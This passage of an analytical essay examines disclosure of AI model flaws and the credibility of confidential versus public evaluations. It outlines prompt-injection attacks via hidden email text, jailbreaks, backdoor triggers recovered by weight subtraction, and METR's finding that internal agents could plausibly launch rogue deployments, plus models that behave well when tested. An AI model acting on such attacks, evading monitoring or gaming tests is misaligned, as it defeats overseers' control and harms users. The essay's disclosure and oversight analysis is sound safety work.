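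The zero for criminals using the closed model is a little too low, because they keep whatever they obtained in the first three days and may find another jailbreak on the fourth day.

Attackers don't always control the copy of the model they use. When customers jailbreak a bank's chatbot, for example, the bank runs the model and wants it repaired. If the model is open-weight, installing the repaired version will protect the bank.

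This distinction settles part of an argument between the companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The companies wrote that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Amodei replied that openness doesn't necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and that in some cases where attackers have a strong advantage, it seems at least as likely to help attackers more, Help Net Security reported. The companies are right about flaws that harm the people running the model, provided they install the repairs, but Amodei is right about flaws that those people want to exploit.

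The developer's best chance to address flaws of that sort comes before the weights are public. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Tse and colleagues note that even when it works, a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Another approach is to offer the model through the developer's own servers first and see what people do with it. Confidential review at this stage can still lead to a single repair that reaches every copy.

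### What publishing a flaw adds

Publishing a flaw can help users even after the developer has fixed it. Zenity's attack created an agent that ran on a schedule. OpenAI's fix stopped attackers from using the link, but an agent they had already installed might have kept running, so companies needed to know what to look for. Another flaw that an outsider reported through OpenAI's bug bounty involved commands hidden in emails, such as white text on a white background. The researchers said ChatGPT's business customers would find the attack nearly impossible to detect, according to The Record. Those customers were unlikely to learn of it unless someone told them.

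Publication also reaches other developers. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones. If Zou and colleagues had told only one company about the jailbreak they developed on open-weight models in 2023, it would have remained a threat to other companies' products.

The prospect of publicity can also push a developer to act. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users' complaints. But it also fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, when nothing about them was public. Pressure probably matters most when a repair is expensive or makes the product worse, since developers would most like to postpone those repairs.

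The case against publishing flaws is that attackers read the reports too. People who look for software flaws therefore warn the developer first and publish once there has been time to fix the flaw. AI researchers borrowed the idea in 2019, when OpenAI delayed publishing the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. Critics of the delay also cited computer security. Two students who built their own copy of GPT-2 noted that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

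Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that both sides were relying on a doubtful comparison with software flaws. They said that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, and developers can usually write a fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically over the internet.

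Other fields don't have these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy he knew of was to replace the whole master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Misuse of AI can be equally hard to fix because it often exploits people's habits. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update will stop people recognising one another by voice. The two concluded tentatively that publication would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

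Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research that people could misuse, not about reports of flaws in particular models, but their questions also apply to those reports. The answers differ for closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can change it for everyone at once by updating it on the server. If the developer has really fixed a flaw, publishing it afterwards gives attackers little to use against that developer, though it may help them attack other models with the same flaw. When an open-weight model is fixed, everyone who downloaded the weights has to replace their own copy.

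How much a report helps attackers also depends on what they can already do. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help people most if they can use a method but could not discover it. A new jailbreak for an open-weight model gives such people very little, since they can already remove its refusals, but a recipe for fine-tuning the model to be good at making biological threats could help them a great deal.

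Backdoors create a different problem, because perhaps only the attacker who planted the trigger knows what it is before anyone publishes it. If the finder publishes it when half of the 1,000 organisations have installed the repair, anyone who reads the report can attack the other 500. It would be safer to publish a warning and the repaired weights first and hold back the trigger. The trigger may not stay secret for long, because anyone can compare the repaired weights with the old ones. An entrant in Jane Street's puzzle found a trigger by subtracting one model's weights from another's.

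### Getting a report to the right people

Software researchers have settled rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that his own procedure for AI flaws amounted to writing a paper and posting it online, according to Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog. He also said that if a flaw affects a model that other companies use through an API, it isn't clear whether to tell only the developer or those companies as well.

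Researchers may also be penalized for looking for flaws. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, said that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws. Terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which some tests require. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Open weights make scrutiny easier in this respect, because researchers can test a model on their own computers without an account that the developer could ban.

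Longpre and 33 co-authors, from fields including security, law and machine learning, proposed three remedies in 2025. Researchers would use a standard flaw report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and says how often it occurs. Developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken the developer's testing rules. Developers would also run reporting programmes with bounties that cover safety flaws as well as security flaws.

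The last proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected, such as other developers, hosting sites and companies that build on the model. The public would hear after a delay, which the centre could extend for sensitive flaws. The centre would be particularly useful for open-weight models, because the original developer often doesn't know who is running its weights.

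In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. According to CyberScoop, it builds partly on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges against well-meaning security researchers under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's framework is voluntary, so it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it.

In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. It pays for some flaws that don't count as security vulnerabilities, including ways to make an OpenAI agent do something harmful. But it excludes jailbreaks, some of which OpenAI handles through private programmes, starting with one for ChatGPT Agent that it announced in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). In July OpenAI (2026) made its private programme for biological risks permanent and doubled the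 reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Roughly speaking, the public programme takes reports of flaws that harm users, such as attackers hijacking someone else's agent, while the private one deals with flaws that users could exploit to misuse the model themselves. More caution about publicising the second kind makes sense, because some of those methods could help someone make a weapon.

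One rule of the public programme looks too strict. If an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent, the attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, but an attacker who sent it in 20 emails would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The standard report that Longpre and colleagues propose would include the success rate and let the developer judge how serious the flaw is.

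Anthropic also pays outsiders for jailbreaks. It is drafting a common severity scale with other companies, which would form one part of a standard report. The coordination centre seems to have made the least progress. Zou and colleagues contacted the main developers themselves in 2023, and Zenity still went directly to OpenAI in 2026.

### Do private finds stay private?

Some privately found flaws do become public. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published an account of two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, long after fixing them. The account outlined CAISI's method, which included using ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. Other agent developers could learn where to look, but attackers did not get a working method. Delayed publication of this kind gives the public much of the benefit of disclosure at little risk.

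We know less about the reports that UK AISI sent to OpenAI that summer. OpenAI says some led to changes in its products, some to changes in how it enforces its rules, and some to further training of its filters. It gives slightly more detail about one group of flaws, which were settings that let harmful material into or out of the system without triggering the filters. It doesn't list the reports, rate their severity or say whether any flaws remained unfixed. Another developer could learn from this that such flaws exist, but would still have to search for them in its own system.

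The private bounty for biological risks may disclose even less. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak there may be unable to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. OpenAI could warn them, but its announcement doesn't mention plans to do so.

The flaws that OpenAI described are probably not typical. They appeared in a post about how well its work with the two governments had gone, where a flaw it had failed to fix would have been out of place.

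## Whether outsiders can believe the result

A thorough private evaluation may give the evaluators excellent reasons to think a model is sound, but everyone else has to take their word for it. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, and they don't know what the evaluators left out or what the developer removed.

### What withholding does to a clean report

In the earlier example, a search caught 13 of 20 flawed models and missed seven, so about 8% of its 87 clean reports were wrong. That calculation assumed that the public learns of all 13. If 30% of bad findings never reach the public, and readers see a clean report in their place, about four of the 13 flawed models that the search caught also appear clean. Then 11 of 91 clean reports are wrong, or 12%.

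In the formula for clean reports, *D* becomes *D* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of bad findings that stay secret. Here that is 65% × 70%, or 45.5%, so a clean report gives outsiders no more assurance than one from an open search that catches fewer than half of the flaws. A better search can't fully make up for secrecy. If the evaluators caught every flaw but 30% of their bad findings stayed secret, outsiders would still have a 7% doubt after a clean report, nearly as much as after the ordinary search with all findings published.

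The 30% is invented, and nobody outside the companies could supply a real figure. This uncertainty also hurts honest developers, because readers who suspect that developers in general hide 30% of bad findings will have the same 12% doubt about a developer that hides none, unless it can show them that it is different.

Sometimes a bad finding disappears because no report is ever published. Announcing every review before it starts would help, because the four hidden failures would show up as four reviews without reports, and the error rate among the clean reports would fall back to 8%. An announcement doesn't help when someone cuts the finding from a published report. Readers then need the evaluator to be free to tell them that something is missing and whether it would have changed the conclusion.

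### METR's review of four companies

The fullest public example of a confidential review is the Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. The review covered the companies' internal use of AI from 16 February to 16 March, rather than waiting for a product launch.

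The review had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

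METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months. No company would have chosen that conclusion for its own publicity, which is some evidence that the companies didn't control what METR concluded. However, the conclusion covered four companies together, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so none had much reason to object.

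The companies saw a draft a week before publication. METR told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, though it made some small corrections and additions in response. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, under which METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

METR is unusually frank about the weaknesses that remained. Any company could have left the pilot without outsiders knowing before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR told readers only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions.

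The most serious of these problems is that a company could leave without the public knowing. The published report names four participants, but a reader can't tell whether others started and left after seeing their private reports. Nothing suggests that any did. Still, METR could have removed the doubt by naming the participants on the first day, and companies that intended to stay would have lost little.

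METR also stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing the companies had removed was important to its conclusions. No one but METR and the companies can check this statement, so readers can mostly ignore the redactions only if they trust METR.

An evaluator can reduce how much readers have to take on trust by marking which conclusions depend on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviews part of Anthropic's February risk report, tries to do this. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR judges that an argument in the public text doesn't support its conclusion, readers can check the argument themselves. They have to trust METR only on the parts that rely on the five passages and the answers.

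### What evaluators asked for

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge to admit outside evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". Several groups then tried to define what such a promise must include for anyone to believe the results.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked for five things:

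- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.
- **Variety.** Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
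- **Protection.** An evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion should not face a lawsuit or lose its funding for it.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what a company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff one-to-one.

Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which have such arrangements with AI companies. Better terms would benefit them but would also restrict whom they could work for.

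Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. This makes a clean result much easier to interpret. Evaluators can look for counterexamples to "our model has never tried to switch off its monitoring during internal use", whereas no test can refute "our model is safe". However, a developer may choose claims it expects to survive testing. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

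Even an honest audit can be useless if the question it addresses is too narrow. CDT, an American digital rights organisation, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully (*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, 2026). CDT warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company could answer criticism of one model by pointing to an independent review of another. The think tank Brookings raises a related worry in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

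### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, wrote that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

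The three gave their side in posts and an open letter on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In the letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak and Balesni both believed the real reason for their firing was their work on safety.

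OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It also claimed to have uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it, in a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was about to finish its contracts with outside assessors.

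Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI is asking them to accept a conclusion while it keeps the evidence private. Readers of a confidential evaluation are in the same position. The two accounts may not conflict much, since a person can break a rule about sensitive information while trying to help an outside inquiry.

Whoever is right, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what is safe to say to an evaluator, and the cautious ones will say less in future evaluations. The evaluator may then publish an unredacted report that still lacks the most important facts because nobody mentioned them.

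### What the companies agreed to

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the company's terms on 15 October. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations, according to a source in the Reuters story, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

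OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms that were public by the end of November.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company computers, office space and most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No approval needed. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
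| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December with a few models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
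| METR at OpenAI (planned) | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including unfinished versions of the model and monitoring records | Findings after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the Forum's conditions. The Forum would let a company withhold only the data of customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds its model architecture. This probably matters little for judging whether Anthropic follows its own safety procedures, but it could matter more for judging whether anyone will be able to monitor how a new kind of model reasons.

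OpenAI's agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, says its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

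OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The first claim is too strong. The industry has no enforceable standard, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions under the Forum's AEF-1 standard.

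Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored an alarm for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and there is no log of it, Apollo must leave it out. But according to terms quoted by the blog thezvi, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers wouldn't learn about the alarm, but they would know that the report might leave out a problem.

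Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency", and Apollo considers them essential to the deal. Transluce has similar rights and will list every request it makes for more access, whether OpenAI agreed, and how the answer affected its conclusions. By the arithmetic above, these rights are very valuable because they make it much harder to pass off an incomplete report as a clean one, even though they don't reduce the number of findings that stay secret.

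Evaluators also decide which redactions are worth mentioning. METR could have noted every redaction in its Frontier Risk Report but chose to note only those it thought highly relevant. An outsider would learn more from a count, such as "OpenAI asked for 14 redactions and we accepted 12", which would reveal no secrets.

The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models is harder to get around. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another internal model, it could not publish that result. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get an unredacted version of the findings. The evaluation might then reassure or alarm a few directors while the public learns nothing about the models that worry people most.

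### Money, staff and the next invitation

None of these evaluators should earn more for a favourable report, and some take no fee. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and office space. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably survive losing any one company's support. It has still accepted non-cash help, including the $400,000 in computing credits that it used for the Hugging Face inquiry.

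Access is harder to replace than money. If one foundation stops funding METR, another can take over, but only Anthropic can let anyone examine its internal systems. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the present review. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027. Even without any threat, an evaluator that hopes for better access later has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt now. METR has admitted that relationships influenced its own decisions.

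The developers also choose the evaluators, and OpenAI reviews and approves the individual Transluce staff who come. Some vetting is reasonable, because evaluators can leak secrets or have them stolen. METR reported that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company that can reject individual evaluators can keep out a difficult one, and outsiders would rarely know.

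Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from its evaluations of that company, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules deal with individuals' shares and job moves, but an evaluation company as a whole can also have a conflict. According to thezvi, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to believe they are safe than the other three assessments do.

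The Forum's rule about other significant business could also exclude large consultancies. Anthropic is working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, on testing and evaluation. Whether Accenture would meet the condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic. That kind of information should appear on the first page of an evaluation report.

A regulator or an independent fund could remove most of these pressures by choosing and paying the evaluators, who would then have no reason to worry about being invited back. Companies would lose the power to choose who evaluates their models, and none of the autumn's agreements took that power from them.

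### Public scrutiny by the same standard

Public scrutiny avoids many of these problems, because people who download a model can publish their findings without the developer's approval, and nobody can quietly cancel their access to the file. But nobody is obliged to report on published weights, and they may go unexamined, whereas a chapter that METR agrees to review does get read.

Public findings also vary in quality, as Kruger's mistaken solutions to Jane Street's backdoor puzzles showed. Many public testers, including Cisco and CrowdStrike, have something to sell, so readers can't assume they are disinterested. Readers can't assume that of confidential reviewers either.

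The great advantage of public scrutiny is that other people can repeat a test, so readers don't have to trust whoever reported the flaw. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that CrowdStrike was right about DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, and a university with no commercial interest in the result runs the same prompts on the same weights. If the university would confirm a real effect 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, a confirmation should raise your belief from 70% to about 95%, which is more than any statement about CrowdStrike's independence should raise it.

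Repeating a test is much weaker evidence for or against the original result when the model is closed, because the developer may have changed the model between the two tests, as Michaelov and colleagues warned. Even with downloaded weights, others can repeat the test only if the first researcher reports the settings and prompts.

Repeating a test protects readers against dishonest or careless testers, but it doesn't fix flaws in the test itself. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, ten laboratories that run the same questions will get the same reassuring result.

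Repeatability also helps much more with reports of flaws than with reports that there are none. Anyone can confirm a jailbreak on published weights by trying it. "I looked for a week and found nothing" is hard to check without spending another week, and few people will do that for an unknown volunteer. A confidential review that finds no flaws is more informative if it states how much the reviewers searched, as long as readers believe that claim.

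The questions and answers in a public test can also end up in the training data of later models. A model that has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can work out half of the rest will score 65, although its real ability is closer to 50. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then others can't repeat the test.

For open-weight models, testers can avoid this problem by writing new questions after the weights are released, running the test, and publishing everything. The answers can't have been in the training data, because the model was finished before the questions existed, and the published weights can't change afterwards. Anyone can then check the result on that model, even after the questions have become useless for testing newer ones.

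Evaluators could also do more to make their reports comparable. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), observes that companies, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers have different interests and therefore different habits of disclosure. It proposes general principles for all four groups. A volunteer's blog post sometimes contains more evidence than a government summary, and a shared format would help readers see when it does.

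### Who is reassured across borders

Belief also depends on where the reader is. An official in London may trust a clean report on an American model because the UK's own institute helped to test it. An official in Beijing might assume that 80% of bad findings about an American company would stay secret. If that official had put the chance of a flaw at 20%, a clean report from a search that catches 65% of flaws would lower it only to about 18%. The same report would lower it to about 8% for someone who started at 20% but believed that the evaluators had published everything.

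An official can download an open-weight model and test it instead of relying on a report. American testers have done this with Chinese models. CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Earlier that year, METR found that DeepSeek's latest models could do about as much on their own as the leading models of late 2024.

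CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in the success of American companies. That would be a good reason to doubt its results if nobody else could check them, but DeepSeek, the Chinese government or a university in Brazil can run similar tests on the same weights and publish their own results if they disagree. The same goes for Anthropic's report on the cyberattack risk from Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

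A tester who gets no help from the developer may also not know how to get the best out of the model, so a low score for ability could reflect the tester's inexperience. CAISI's 94% doesn't show how DeepSeek's own app would respond, since the app may have filters. The figure is more useful to a company that wants to build on DeepSeek than to a government worried about criminals, who can remove the refusals anyway.

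A foreign government can check much less about a closed American model, as the next table shows.

| What the government wants to check | Chinese open-weight model | Closed American model |
|---|---|---|
| How the model does on a secret test | It can run the test on its own computers | It has to send its questions to the developer's servers |
| What the model can do without its refusals | It can remove them | It needs a helpful-only version from the developer |
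| Whether an old result still holds | It can rerun the test on the same weights | It depends on the developer to keep that version available |
| What was in the training data | Usually nothing it can check | Nothing, unless the developer agrees |
| Whether the developer has a stronger model | Nothing it can check | Nothing, unless the developer lets someone in |

Even ordinary access to a closed model can end without warning. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, a foreign regulator halfway through a test would have had to stop. The UK's institute gets far better access, but by agreement with the companies, and most governments have no such agreement. Those governments can either trust the British findings or do without them. A secure enclave might one day let them run their own tests, if the developer agreed to take part.

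The last row of the table is the same for both kinds of model. A published file shows what other people can now do with that model, but not what the developer has kept. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it already had a more capable closed model, o3. Someone who spent months studying the gpt-oss weights would have learned little about o3 and nothing about whatever OpenAI was training at the time. A Chinese developer could also publish one model and keep a better one for itself or its government.

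Reviewers need inside access to learn about models that a developer uses only internally. Readers in other countries have to trust METR's account of what it saw at the four American companies, and METR named no Chinese developer among the participants.
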